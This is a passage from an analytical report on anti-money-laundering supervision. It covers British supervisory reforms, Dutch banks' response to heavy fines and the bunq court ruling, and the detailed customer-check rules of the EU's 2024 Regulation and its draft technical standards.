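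Together, the review and the FSA's 2011 findings suggest that British firms were too strict with some customers and too lax with others. Firms took the course that cost them least, so a care-home resident could have difficulty for lack of a passport, while banks let rich foreign customers avoid questions about their wealth.

### A supervisor for the supervisors

The government's first response dealt with the professional bodies. The government had raised the idea of "supervising the supervisors" in its call for information, and the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) began work in 2018. OPBAS oversees the 22 legal and accountancy bodies. It must make their supervision more consistent and effective, and help them share intelligence with each other and the police. The FCA and HMRC are outside its remit, so it could not address the banks' complaints that FCA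 inspectors did not understand their business.

In its first report, OPBAS found that the quality of supervision varied, and it required every professional body to write a plan to fix its failings. The bodies then became much better at meeting the formal requirements. In September 2021 OPBAS published a tougher assessment of whether their work was effective. More than 80% of the bodies had no effective risk-based approach. A third did not properly separate their supervisory work from lobbying for their members, and only half used their supervisory tools effectively.

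FATF's 2018 evaluation of Britain found that some professional bodies decided how often to inspect firms by simple measures such as fee income. By those measures, a two-person law firm that sets up companies for foreign clients might get fewer visits than a large firm that handles divorces. The 2021 findings therefore support the firms' claim that many supervisors did not follow a risk-based approach themselves, though in some cases the result was too little supervision.

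The FCA also changed how it inspects the 14 largest banks. FATF had questioned its fixed four-year cycle, and the FCA replaced it with shorter reviews that each examine particular risks at several firms at once. These reviews let the FCA see large banks more often and compare how they handle the same problem. Comparison is useful if the firms are alike, but in 2017 one firm complained that an inspector had held it to the standard of a very different business.

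The FCA also replaced many visits with desk reviews, in which staff examine a firm's papers without visiting it. It made 98 visits and 38 desk reviews in 2017–18, against 30 visits and 147 desk reviews in 2019–20. This let the FCA look at more firms, but desk reviews probably favour firms with tidy paperwork. FSA staff had found many of the worst failures in 2011 by reading customer files and interviewing the people responsible.

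Penalties became much larger in the same period. The FCA fined Standard Chartered £102.2 million in 2019 and HSBC £63.9 million in 2021. It also brought its first successful criminal prosecution under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007, against NatWest, which a court fined £264.8 million in December 2021.

### The same complaints in 2022

The Treasury asked for evidence again between July and October 2021 and received 94 responses. HM Treasury's *Review of the UK’s AML/CFT regulatory and supervisory regime* (2022) reports complaints similar to those in the Cutting Red Tape review. Many respondents said that supervisors had a poor understanding of firms' risks and that front-line staff tended to take a tick-box approach. Supervisors replied that firms needed to improve their own understanding.

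The government accepted part of the criticism. It thought senior staff at the supervisors had a sensible view of the risk-based approach, but saw a gap between that view and firms' experience of individual dealings with supervisors. This conclusion goes further than the 2017 review, which only reported the complaint, but it still rests mostly on what firms said. The government promised to investigate how supervisors trained and directed their front-line staff.

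Respondents disagreed about the cause of tick-box compliance. Many blamed the remaining mandatory checks, which they thought encouraged staff to treat all compliance as a list. Others, often from industries with many small firms, doubted that a risk-based approach could work at all and wanted more detailed instructions. Some suggested a separate set of fixed requirements for small firms. An accountant who works alone might well prefer this, because a list is quicker than a risk assessment and gives more certainty. The government rejected the suggestion, partly because separate requirements might have put Britain in breach of the international standard.

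The Treasury also refused to change the rule that a firm relying on another firm's checks is liable for them. Some respondents had proposed that the firm should only have to make sure that the checks had been done, without answering for their accuracy. The Treasury agreed that more firms would then use reliance but feared that they would take less responsibility for their customers. The property buyer's five firms would therefore have had the same reason to repeat each other's checks in 2022 as in 2017.

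Firms said that simplified due diligence took as much effort as ordinary due diligence because they still had to complete every step, though they could vary how and when they did so. The government kept the requirement to complete every step because it comes from the international standard.

In one respect, British law had become stricter since the Cutting Red Tape review. Lawyers and estate agents often keep many clients' money in a single bank account, called a pooled client account. Until 2017 banks could automatically apply simplified checks to lawyers' pooled accounts, without checking each client whose money was in them. New regulations implementing a European directive removed this automatic treatment. Businesses in many industries then had trouble getting pooled accounts, even when banks rated them as low risk. The Treasury planned to consult on a wider exemption.

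The government also considered relaxing the mandatory checks on British politicians and their families, whom the same directive had treated the same way as foreign ones. The international standard does not make these checks mandatory for domestic politicians, and the national risk assessment had found that they posed less risk. But the government kept the mandatory enhanced checks on foreign politicians and on customers from listed high-risk countries. It argued that some firms would otherwise accept large risks for profit, as the FSA had found in 2011.

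Banks also said that fines in finance were far higher than in other industries, which had led them to invest heavily in their controls but also to avoid customers who were risky or expensive to check. The Treasury did not try to measure how much of the spending was unnecessary. It cited an estimate that compliance cost financial institutions £28.7 billion a year, but cautioned that the research was hard to verify and had been commissioned by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. Even an accurate total would not separate the cost of useful checks from the cost of defensive ones.

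The Treasury offered four options for the structure of supervision without choosing between them. It could give OPBAS more powers, possibly including the power to fine, or cut the number of supervising professional bodies from 22 to between two and six. It could create one public supervisor for lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies and trusts. Or it could create a single supervisor for every business under the regulations, including banks and casinos. The more drastic options could make supervision more consistent but risked losing experienced staff and weakening supervision for several years during the change.

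### Moving professional firms to the FCA

The Treasury consulted on the options in 2023 and announced its decision on 21 October 2025. Legal Futures' *FCA to take over anti-money laundering supervision of all lawyers* reported that the Treasury had chosen a single supervisor for professional services, but had given the job to the FCA instead of a new organisation. In City AM's *FCA to take control of anti-money laundering supervision of professional service firms*, the minister Lucy Rigby said the change would bring professional firms into line with similar parts of the economy that already had a public supervisor.

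The FCA will take over supervision from the 22 professional bodies, and from HMRC for accountants and company formation firms. That should leave the FCA, HMRC and the Gambling Commission as the only supervisors. Roughly 60,000 firms will move to the FCA, according to *Unfinished Business* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank.

The government introduced the necessary legislation, the Financial Services and Markets Bill, on 19 May 2026. The House of Lords passed it in September, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) page showed it at committee stage in the House of Commons on 27 November. According to the Law Society of Scotland (2026), the Bill only prepares for the transfer of supervision, which will require further regulations from ministers. Rose (2026), in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*, reports the timetable that the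 Treasury minister Lord Pitt-Watson gave peers, under which the FCA should start supervising the first firms before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030.

Supporters of the change mainly cite the professional bodies' record. *A super vision?*, by the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption, says that lawyers and accountants have long escaped effective supervision, and welcomes the FCA's willingness to impose credible fines on large firms. OPBAS's findings support the first point. Larger fines may also lead small law firms, which have less money to spend on compliance, to adopt some of the defensive behaviour already common in banks.

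The professional bodies and some peers object to the cost and to double regulation. A law firm will answer to the FCA on money laundering and to its existing regulator on everything else. Lord Vaux of Harrowden complained that the government's impact assessment barely considered this. Lord Pitt-Watson did not expect costs to rise materially, but knew of no calculation of the cost for firms moving from one supervisor to two.

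Scottish Legal News' *Law Society* (2026) describes a more specific objection from the Law Society of Scotland. The FCA could stop a law firm from handling property sales while the firm still held its clients' money. The Law Society can currently step in to complete a sale, but it believes that neither body would have that power after the change, and buyers could wait a long time for their money. The Law Society is defending its own role, and Parliament could deal with the problem by giving one of the bodies that power.

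The reform should reduce conflict between supervisors. It may do less about tick-box inspections, because the most specific complaints about them in 2017 came from financial firms and were about the FCA. Businesses told the 2017 review that they benefited from a regulator that knew them, and RUSI argues that risk-based supervision works only if the supervisor understands the firms. The FCA will have to learn how law and accountancy firms work, from sole practitioners to multinationals. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the FCA seemed to want the professional bodies to go on providing guidance and education, in effect unpaid. Lord Pitt-Watson said firms should move to the FCA only once it had trained its staff and told firms clearly enough what to expect.

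## Dutch banks after heavy penalties, from 2018

In the 2000s, Dutch banks ran almost no risk of a heavy fine for failing to report suspect payments, and they reported few. From 2018 penalties rose sharply, while the law stayed risk-based and the courts changed little. Public prosecutors fined ING, the country's largest bank, €675 million in a 2018 settlement over its controls, according to Projective Group's *Enforcing AML*. ABN AMRO reached a similar settlement in 2021 that included a €300 million fine. The number of transactions banks reported each year rose more than elevenfold between 2017 and 2021. In 2022 DNB, the Dutch central bank, concluded that banks were sometimes checking low-risk customers too much and that its own supervision had contributed.

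### Staff, files and reports

From 2018, DNB could in certain cases fine a bank up to 20% of its net turnover, compared with a maximum of €150,000 in 2007. It also had to publish formal measures.

For many banks, the pressure came mainly through remediation, the repairs DNB requires when it finds shortcomings. In 2022, 28 banks, including the larger ones, were correcting how they checked customers and monitored and reported payments. This included putting old customer files in order, which Britain's FSA had once rejected as too expensive.

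The four largest Dutch retail banks put their spending on money laundering controls at more than €1.1 billion in 2021, according to DNB's *From recovery to balance* (September 2022). This was 8% of their administrative costs, and about a quarter of it went on remediation. These banks had more than 10,000 full-time staff working on the controls, out of nearly 13,000 in the whole sector. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that about one in five bank employees now does this work.

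The number of reports grew as follows.

| Year | Unusual transactions reported by banks | Bank transactions judged suspicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22,789 | 4,163 | 18% |
| 2018 | 67,524 | 15,437 | 23% |
| 2019 | 147,952 | 12,919 | 9% |
| 2020 | 245,143 | 40,382 | 16% |
| 2021 | 262,991 | 47,325 | 18% |

The number had already nearly quadrupled between 2007 and 2017, before the large fines, but then it almost tripled in a single year.

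The crying-wolf model predicts that very heavy fines produce more reports and less information. Banks did file many more reports, but the financial intelligence unit judged about the same proportion suspicious in 2021 as in 2017, so banks had passed on eleven times as many suspicious transactions. If banks had only added worthless reports to a fixed number of good ones, that proportion would have fallen to about 2%.

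However, the ratio is a weak measure of quality. The unit calls a transaction suspicious partly because a name matches the records of the police, the prosecutors or the agency that collects fines. A match can mean that the authorities already knew about the customer. Banks told DNB that the unit was slow to follow up their reports, which hardly ever led to criminal proceedings. Convictions for money laundering rose from about 600 in 2016 to about 1,100 in 2020, but DNB's figures do not show how many began with a bank's report.

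The four banks ended their relationships with 7,700 customers in 2021 over money laundering or terrorist financing risks, about twice as many as in 2016. These were 0.02% of their private customers and 0.17% of their business customers. The banks also turned away roughly 7,000 applicants for the same reason, and restricted the services of about 45,000 existing customers, for example by limiting their use of cash.

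The banks dropped about 37,000 more customers for other reasons, including fraud and commercial policy. The cost of checking unprofitable customers may also have influenced some of the commercial decisions.

### What the central bank concluded in 2022

DNB said that banks check customers too little when they underestimate the risk and burden them unnecessarily when they overestimate it. It said that supervisors paid close attention to underestimated risks and also had a role in countering "over-compliance".

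DNB found evidence that banks were carrying out excessive checks. Banks had asked politicians, and even politicians' children, for extra information that their risk often did not justify. They also did not feel free to relax their checks on a customer with one high-risk feature, such as being a foundation, even when the chance of money laundering was negligible. DNB concluded that banks were applying an open standard as if it were a set of rules because they feared breaking the law and having to answer to the supervisor.

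DNB also phoned 31 people who had contacted its information desk about anti-money-laundering measures. Some complained that banks had asked for tax returns, balances at other banks and information from the distant past. Almost all of them supported the fight against money laundering but found the banks' approach rigid.

Many of the customers whom banks dropped over laundering risks had a low or moderate risk rating. DNB thought this might be a sign of faulty ratings. Another possible explanation is that some low-risk customers lost their accounts because they did not answer their bank's questions, since refusing to cooperate counted as a laundering-related reason.

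None of this shows how common excessive checks were. The 31 callers had chosen to complain, the banks had an interest in lighter supervision, and DNB did not compare a sample of customer files with the risk each customer posed. The banks also said they generally had no reason to ask low-risk private customers for more information. But DNB was partly responsible for the problem, so it had little reason to exaggerate it.

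DNB supervisor Loes Wenink acknowledged that responsibility more directly than the study did. In Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022), she said that banks sometimes checked low-risk customers too much out of caution, and added: "We are aware that our supervision sometimes contributes to this." She thought that authorities and banks had to accept that lighter checks would miss some cases.

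DNB proposed to publish guidance on low-risk situations as well as high-risk ones. Its proposed low-risk examples included politically exposed persons who use only low-risk products, foundations with a small annual turnover, ordinary current accounts, small loans, and savings accounts that do not accept cash. It also said that not every breach would lead to a fine, and that a sensible risk assessment that later turned out badly was not necessarily a management failure. A bank that had sensibly rated a restaurant as low risk would therefore not necessarily be at fault if the owner was later arrested.

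Some of the proposals needed new legislation. DNB suggested that firms report only transactions they had reasonable grounds to suspect, instead of all "unusual" ones. This would reduce the number of reports, but banks would take over some of the sorting that the intelligence unit does with access to police files. DNB also wanted the unit to tell banks why it had judged a transaction suspicious, and wanted banks to be able to pool their transaction data. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had already objected to a bill on joint monitoring because of its effect on privacy.

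### The bunq judgment

A month later, a court ruled on how much freedom the risk-based law gave bunq, an online bank whose customers do everything through an app. According to the trade publication Computable, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly what the account was for. bunq instead gave each new customer a standard profile. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* describes the profile's typical user as aged 18 to 60, with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq had derived the profile from customer data with the help of artificial intelligence, and the vast majority of its customers fitted it.

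Suppose a student opens an account, receives wages from a café and pays her rent. Under bunq's method, the bank does not need to ask her why she wants the account, because the payments match the profile. If €40,000 arrives from abroad, the payment stands out and the bank can ask about it. DNB objected that giving everyone the same profile did not amount to investigating the purpose of each relationship. A customer who planned to launder small sums could fit the profile, although he could also lie if asked.

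In July 2019 DNB formally instructed bunq to change its practice. bunq objected, went to court in Rotterdam, and then took the case to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such disputes, which ruled on 18 October 2022. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a later decision on an objection by bunq, sets out what the tribunal upheld and rejected.

| What DNB had demanded or alleged | Who won |
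|---|---|
| bunq failed to establish the purpose of the relationship | bunq |
| bunq failed to monitor transactions adequately | bunq |
| bunq's general procedures for managing integrity risks were deficient | bunq |
| bunq had to obtain outside validation and a management statement | bunq |
| bunq did too little to identify the people behind corporate customers | DNB |
| bunq did too little to investigate the source of customers' funds | DNB |
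| bunq broke the rules on politically exposed persons | DNB |

The tribunal read the law as prescribing a result and leaving the method to the bank. The bank has to know the purpose of the relationship, but the law does not require it to learn this by asking. DNB therefore had to prove that bunq's profile did not produce the required knowledge, and it did not. The tribunal accepted that bunq could also use the profile to monitor payments.

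This freedom did not help bunq where it had failed to achieve the required result. If a customer's payslip shows a salary far too small for the sums going through the account, the bank has to ask more questions, whatever method it uses. The tribunal held that DNB may tell a bank its judgement was wrong, provided DNB explains why the bank missed the required result.

bunq (2022) told its customers that it had won a historic case and that the court had ruled "firmly in favor" of its philosophy. This was fair about its technology but left out the three duties on which it had lost.

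### Who has to prove what

British firms had to be able to justify their checks, especially when they departed from industry guidance. Dutch law also requires banks to record how they match their checks to the risk. But DNB must prove any breach it alleges, and after the bunq judgment it could not do so by pointing out that other banks ask a question that the accused bank does not.

In practice, the firm still bears much of the burden of doing things differently. bunq waited more than three years for the final ruling on the instruction, and DNB fined it twice in August 2020 during that wait. Allen & Overy notes that banks seldom take their supervisor to court, and Computable described bunq as the only bank that had dared to do so. A large bank that has just paid a heavy fine can avoid such a dispute by adding one question to its application form.

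The judgment also made DNB's work harder. DNB reduced the scope of the 2020 fines in December 2022, and the Rotterdam court cut the amounts substantially in August 2023. In its next investigation, DNB examined whether 36 bunq customer files showed that the bank had achieved the required result, and found that 24 did not. It did not criticise the design of bunq's monitoring system. DNB then examined four high-risk files in detail and fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) explains that bunq had not investigated its alerts in enough depth, and could not show why it had reported some transactions but not similar ones.

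bunq complained that DNB had picked unusual files, partly with a statistical model that finds outliers, and had studied four of them in a depth impossible for analysts who handle thousands. It also said that eight of the ten most recent files had passed. DNB replied that the law requires adequate checks on every customer, so it did not matter whether the files were typical. Its rejection of the objection runs to 93 pages, far more than it would take to prove that a bank had missed a cash threshold. bunq appealed in November 2025.

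### Standards for doing less

DNB and the banks also tried to agree in advance on what lighter checks should look like. DNB held round-table meetings with the sector, and the Dutch Banking Association wrote risk-based standards with contributions from DNB and the finance ministry.

NL Times' *Dutch banks loosen anti-money laundering investigations of politically-exposed persons* (2023) reports that one standard, on politically exposed persons, distinguishes between positions by their exposure to corruption and encourages banks to be less invasive unless the situation calls for more scrutiny. On this reasoning, a minister who awards large contracts should face closer questions than a politician's student daughter who has only a savings account.

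Like the British industry guidance, the standards protect a bank that follows them. The British guidance mostly gave firms a reason to collect the listed information, whereas the Dutch standards describe when a bank can stop asking for more. The Dutch standards could still encourage mechanical compliance if banks relax their checks only in the listed cases.

In October 2023, DNB proposed changing its guidance to prevent overly strict controls. The legal guide Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* suggests that the proposal could be connected to bunq's court victory. DNB had already announced this direction before the ruling, so the judgment may only have made the change more urgent.

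### Little measured change by 2026

In 2025 DNB surveyed five banks on how they treated four groups of low-risk customers, including charities. DNB's *Proportionality in perspective* explained that complaints and other signs had raised doubts about whether banks' efforts were proportionate, and concluded that the law allowed more tailored treatment. The finance minister, Eelco Heinen, told parliament that the survey underlined the progress made (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He added that FATF's 2025 guidance on financial inclusion had named the Netherlands several times as a good example.

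The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, reached a less favourable conclusion in March 2026. It found that DNB's remediation programmes had in practice led banks to carry out rigorous checks that were not risk-based (*Executive summary*, 2026). In the period from 2019 to 2024, the auditors found little of the change of course that DNB had announced in 2022. DNB also did not assess whether its supervision worked.

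A bank in remediation has a deadline and a list of shortcomings to correct. Running the same full check on every file is probably the easiest way to show that the work is finished, because a bank that applies lighter checks to some files has to defend each decision to a supervisor who has already criticised its judgement. Banks can therefore resort to tick-box compliance during remediation even if no new fine is likely.

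The available figures show no clear reduction in effort. The banks that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined had about 13,000 full-time staff on this work in 2024, roughly as many as the whole sector had in 2021. The court's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026) puts their costs at €1.6 billion, against nearly €1.4 billion for the sector in 2021, though higher wages could explain some of the difference. It also reports signs of discrimination against some customers.

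The audit period ended about a year after the standard on politically exposed persons appeared, so it was too early to judge the standards' full effect. Heinen similarly said that the government had announced a new approach after the period ended. But he accepted that banks still applied the risk-based approach too little, asked some customers unnecessary questions, and left some people feeling discriminated against. He held the banks primarily responsible for fixing these problems.

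Automation may also reduce staff numbers soon. DutchNews.nl's *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025) reports that banks expect to cut these jobs within two years as artificial intelligence takes over routine work. This would make checks cheaper but not necessarily fewer.

### Neglect, new law and fear

Dutch banks reported far more after penalties rose, which suggests that their earlier restraint depended at least partly on low fines. But some of the increase was overdue. Heinen told parliament that banks had needed large remediation programmes because they did not have the basics in order. The tribunal, which was sceptical of DNB on other points, agreed that bunq had neglected several duties. If Dutch banks had been missing laundering for years, they should have been checking and reporting more. The steady ratio of suspicious transactions is consistent with banks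 having missed laundering. The few, well-chosen reports of 2007 may have reflected good judgement, but may also have covered only the most obvious cases.

New law also added to banks' work. When the Netherlands implemented a European directive in 2018, it made clear that banks had to keep the information from all their customer checks. Previously, the duty had mainly covered documents used to identify customers and owners. This change would have made customer files longer even without any fines.

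The same directive extended mandatory enhanced checks to domestic politicians and their families. The questions to politicians' children, DNB's best-known example of excess, therefore resulted partly from a fixed rule, although banks could decide how much to ask. Heinen said that whenever firms had told him a Dutch requirement was stricter than those elsewhere, it had turned out to be European. The next European law will replace much of the Dutch one.

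Neglect and new law explain much of the growth in staff and reports, but not why banks treated negligible-risk customers as high-risk. Banks told DNB that they did so out of fear of the supervisor, and the Court of Audit's findings on remediation support this explanation. It is unknown how much of the €1.6 billion went on checking these customers.

Some banks were also still doing too little. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch banks need better money laundering checks and more vigilence* reports on a DNB review that began in July 2022. DNB found that banks differed widely and that some were delaying or scaling back improvements to their controls. The review began two months before DNB published its call for balance, so it cannot show whether the softer message encouraged the delays.

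## The European Union writes detailed rules again

Many of the requirements that Dutch firms complained about came from European law. The European Union adopted money laundering directives in 2005 and 2015. A directive sets goals that member states must meet, so each country wrote the duties into its own law and its own supervisors enforced them. In 2024 the EU adopted Regulation 2024/1624, which will bind firms directly from 10 July 2027. That year it also created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, which will supervise some of the riskiest financial firms itself. The regulation keeps the risk-based approach but sets far more detailed requirements than the directives did.

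### One approach, many national versions

The 2005 directive contained the risk-based duties that Britain implemented through its 2007 Regulations. It allowed simplified checks mainly for listed types of customer.

The 2015 directive replaced these automatic categories with judgement. Before applying lighter checks, a firm had to establish that a customer was low-risk, using lists of factors that the directive offered only as examples. As a result, British lawyers' pooled client accounts no longer received lighter treatment automatically. The directive also required every government to assess the risks in its own country.

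Both directives set minimum standards, and member states could adopt stricter ones. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) blames this arrangement for fragmented rules and for gaps in supervision that criminals could exploit. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), a consultation paper published that February, agrees and adds that firms working in several countries faced legal uncertainty and extra costs. The paper does not estimate these costs, and AMLA is hardly a neutral judge because it was created in response to this diagnosis.

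National supervisors also interpreted the risk-based approach differently. In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank regulators, worked with experts from other national authorities to review seven supervisors in five member states. The review found that the supervisors understood the international and European standards in general terms but had difficulty applying the risk-based approach. Many still tested whether banks had met prescribed requirements and found it hard to judge whether the banks' controls worked.

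British firms had made much the same complaint about their inspectors in 2017, but they stood to benefit from lighter supervision. The EBA did not, so its finding is stronger evidence of tick-box inspection. Seven authorities cannot represent the whole EU, though, and the heads of the national regulators sit on the EBA's board.

### A supervisor above the national ones

From 2028, AMLA will directly supervise financial firms that operate in at least six member states and have a high risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026). It will supervise up to 40 firms in the first round. A bank that operates only in Portugal will normally keep its Portuguese supervisor, however risky it is.

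AMLA also has to make national supervision more consistent. A&L Goodbody's *AML reform progresses with final RTS on risk assessments* (2026) describes standards for assessing a financial firm's inherent risk, which comes from its customers and products, and its residual risk, which remains after its controls are taken into account. If supervisors in Dublin and Vienna use the same method, they should be less likely to reach opposite views of similar banks. The method also gives firms credit for their controls, as FATF has asked supervisors to do since 2025.

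Penalties will also follow a common scheme. AMLA wants every supervisor to assess the same breach in the same way. A&O Shearman's *AMLA final draft RTS on pecuniary sanctions* (2026) reports that the final draft, published in July, sorts breaches into four levels of severity. Banks might be less fearful if they had a better idea of what a given mistake could cost them. But the scheme could also lead to heavier fines in countries that have relied on warnings, and banks there could become more cautious, as Dutch banks did after their penalties rose.

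### What the Regulation fixes

The Regulation covers banks, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and others that already had duties. It also adds new types of business, including crowdfunding platforms, football clubs and agents, and companies that help people obtain residence rights by investing.

Article 22 lists what a firm must collect about an ordinary customer. For a person, this includes all names, the place and full date of birth, every nationality, the usual address, any national identification number and, where available, the tax number. For a company, it includes the legal form, name, registered office, main place of business, legal representatives, and the names of any nominees, who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf. A firm can't leave an item out because it seems pointless for a particular customer, unless the lighter regime for low-risk customers applies.

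The Regulation treats anyone who holds 25% or more of a company as a beneficial owner, whereas the 2015 directive generally used "more than 25%". If four sisters each own a quarter of a hotel company, a bank must now identify all four. Under the old test, none of them counted as an owner through her shares alone, and the bank might have recorded the company's senior managers instead. Shares held through other companies also count, and firms multiply the percentages along the chain, so someone who owns half of a holding company that owns half of the hotel has 25%.

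People are tempted to stay just below a fixed threshold, as they were with the $10,000 cash rule. The Regulation therefore also counts anyone who controls a company in another way, for example through a right to appoint most of its directors. A clerk can look up a shareholding in a register, but finding this kind of control may mean reading contracts and asking questions. The European Commission can also lower the threshold for types of company it considers riskier.

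Article 26 requires firms to update customer information at least once a year for high-risk customers and at least every five years for all others. A bank with two million ordinary customers would have to update an average of 400,000 files a year. The firm's own risk rating determines which limit applies, so the restaurant that one bank rated low and an inspector rated medium would have a five-year limit under either rating, and a one-year limit only if the bank moved it to high risk.

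The table below shows which of the main requirements a firm can follow without using its own judgement. Details from the technical standards come from AMLA's February 2026 draft.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the listed identity details | Regulation, Article 22 | Rule |
| Identify anyone who owns 25% or more | Regulation, Article 52 | Rule |
| Identify anyone who controls the company in another way | Regulation, Article 53 | Judgement |
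| Understand why the customer wants the service | Regulation, Article 25; draft, Article 18 | Judgement, with lists of information to choose from |
| Update files within one or five years | Regulation, Article 26 | Rule, once the firm has rated the customer |
| Delay verification for a low-risk customer | Regulation, Article 33 | Judgement, up to a limit of 60 days |
| Check that an ownership structure makes sense | Draft, Article 11 | Judgement |
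| Treat a structure as complex | Draft, Article 12 | Mostly a rule |
| Check for politically exposed persons before taking on a customer | Draft, Article 19 | Rule; the firm decides how often to repeat it |
| Be satisfied that a high-risk customer's money is lawful | Regulation, Article 34; draft, Article 27 | Judgement, with examples of evidence |

### The technical standards

The Regulation left many details to technical standards, which AMLA drafts and the Commission adopts as binding law. The EBA prepared the first version with experts from 60 supervisors and consulted firms, consumer groups and the EU's data protection bodies. It received 170 written responses and revised the text. In October 2025 it passed the revised version to AMLA, which kept most of it.

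Some of the articles are precise. A firm must record at least a customer's country of birth, and any further detail about the birthplace shown on the identity document. To verify someone remotely, it must normally use an electronic identity scheme that meets one of the two higher levels of assurance in EU law. It may use another method, such as a video check of a passport, only if electronic identification is unavailable or the firm cannot reasonably expect the person to provide it.

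Other articles give firms a choice. To verify a beneficial owner's identity, a firm must consult a public register other than the central register of owners, collect information from the customer or other sources, or do both. The examples of such information include the utility bill, which British industry guidance had made a customary request.

The article on the purpose of an account also gives firms lists of information to choose from. It covers five subjects, such as the expected payments and the source of the money, and requires at least one item on each "where necessary". AMLA explained that a firm should first consider whether it already knows enough. This seems to leave room for bunq's method of comparing customers with a standard profile, though a supervisor could still argue that a profile built from other customers' data gives too little information about a new one.

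Article 12 shows how AMLA turned a vague idea into something close to a rule. A firm must treat an ownership structure as complex if there are three or more layers between the customer and the beneficial owner and at least two of four conditions apply. The conditions are:

- a trust, foundation or similar arrangement in one of the layers
- companies registered outside the EU
- nominee shareholders or directors
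- a structure that hides ownership without a legitimate economic reason.

Anyone can check the first three, but the fourth requires judgement. A family business with three layers, a foundation and a nominee shareholder would count as complex even if its bank had understood the arrangement for decades.

Firms may need to be satisfied that a high-risk customer's money came from lawful activities, but the draft standards leave them to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The draft suggests evidence such as tax returns, payslips, audited accounts, inheritance papers and contracts of sale. In 2011 British banks had accepted leftover shopping money as an explanation of a customer's wealth. Nothing similar is on the draft's list, and an inspector could now point that out. But the list is open-ended, and a rich customer with forged accounts could satisfy it more easily than an honest customer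 who has lost his papers.

### What firms may skip

For low-risk customers, Article 33 of the Regulation lets firms verify identity up to 60 days after the business relationship begins, update files less often and collect less information about the purpose of the account. The EU (2024) requires firms to write specific measures for each type of low-risk customer into their procedures. They must also limit what a customer can do before verification, for example by restricting the number or size of transactions. A bank could let a student receive her first wages while she waits for a new passport, but block large transfers until it has seen the passport.

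Some of this freedom is limited in practice. A bank can update the file of a pensioner with a basic account less often, but it still has to do so within five years, which is also the limit for a customer of ordinary risk. The bank gains only if it would otherwise update ordinary files more often than the law requires.

The Regulation required AMLA to specify simplified measures. AMLA looked for measures beyond those in Article 33 but found none it could add without creating exemptions, which only the legislature could do. Simplified measures must still cover every part of the ordinary procedure, as they do in Britain.

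The draft does shorten the list of identity details for low-risk people. The firm needs only their names, place and date of birth, and nationalities or refugee status, roughly what a passport shows. It does not need a home address, a requirement that kept many poor South Africans from opening accounts. If somebody has a legitimate reason for lacking ordinary papers, the firm can accept a simpler official document and obtain any missing details by "other credible means". AMLA gives refugees, homeless people and other vulnerable people as examples. The British care-home resident with an expired passport would have a good case for this treatment, whatever her risk rating.

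Two provisions come closer to precise exemptions. One covers pooled client accounts. The bank need not identify each client if five conditions hold:

- The account holder can supply the clients' details immediately on request.
- The account holder has money laundering duties, in the EU or in a country with equally strong rules.
- A supervisor effectively enforces those duties.
- The bank rates the relationship as low-risk.
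- The bank is satisfied that the account holder checks its clients properly.

A law firm can quickly show a bank that it meets the second condition. The bank's judgment on the last two could be faulted in hindsight, so a cautious bank could still refuse the account or ask for every client's name.

The other provision concerns small prepaid payment instruments, such as gift cards. The Regulation lets supervisors exempt these instruments from some customer checks if the instruments meet four conditions, including a €150 ceiling and a ban on reloading. Supervisors decide how far the exemption goes. The draft lists eleven risk factors, such as whether a card works in only one country, but supervisors need to consider only one of them. Issuers know which checks apply once their supervisor has decided, but two supervisors could treat similar cards differently.

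### Objections and changes

The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) wanted more flexibility in how banks identify and verify customers. It asked AMLA not to make banks verify people again if they had already done so properly, and wanted a pragmatic approach to places of birth and multiple nationalities. These requirements take little work for a single customer, but a bank with millions of files would have to find every missing birthplace.

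Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL (2026), complained that the test for complex structures would automatically catch legitimate companies, and asked for a more qualitative assessment. It also objected that Article 11, which requires a bank to be satisfied that a structure has an economic, legal or other rationale, relied on subjective assessments. Banks seem to dislike both fixed and open tests when they create work. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the draft directly requires only that a bank obtain extra information on a complex structure where necessary, such as an organisation chart. However, a bank might still treat the label as a sign of high risk.

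If nobody qualifies as a company's beneficial owner, a firm has to identify the company's senior managers instead, and the draft requires it to verify them as thoroughly as owners. A company with fifty small shareholders and five senior managers would have to produce identity documents for all five managers. AFME, a trade body for wholesale banks, argued that this would add a great deal of work without a matching reduction in risk. AMLA had already allowed firms to record a manager's office address instead of a home address.

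AMAFI, a French financial markets association, warned that harmonisation must not compromise the risk-based approach. In the same response, it asked for clarification of parts of Article 22 that the draft left vague. South African banks had also wanted both discretion and certainty when their government withdrew its fixed exemptions.

National supervisors of businesses outside finance were more satisfied. They told AMLA that broad principles gave most businesses enough flexibility, and that the main difficulties depended more on the customer's risk than on the firm's industry. The EBA had suggested considering separate standards for these businesses, but AMLA decided against this, partly because lawyers and estate agents also differ greatly from each other.

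AMLA's February draft had already changed the EBA's text on remote verification, complex structures and politically exposed persons. It also clarified when investment funds must identify people who invest through another institution. EY's *Regulatorischer Standard im Focus* explains that funds need not do so automatically or at fixed intervals, and can decide based on the risk.

The draft gave firms up to one year to update the files of existing high-risk customers and up to five years for the rest. Without this transition, every bank in the EU would have faced something like the Dutch remediation programmes at the same time.

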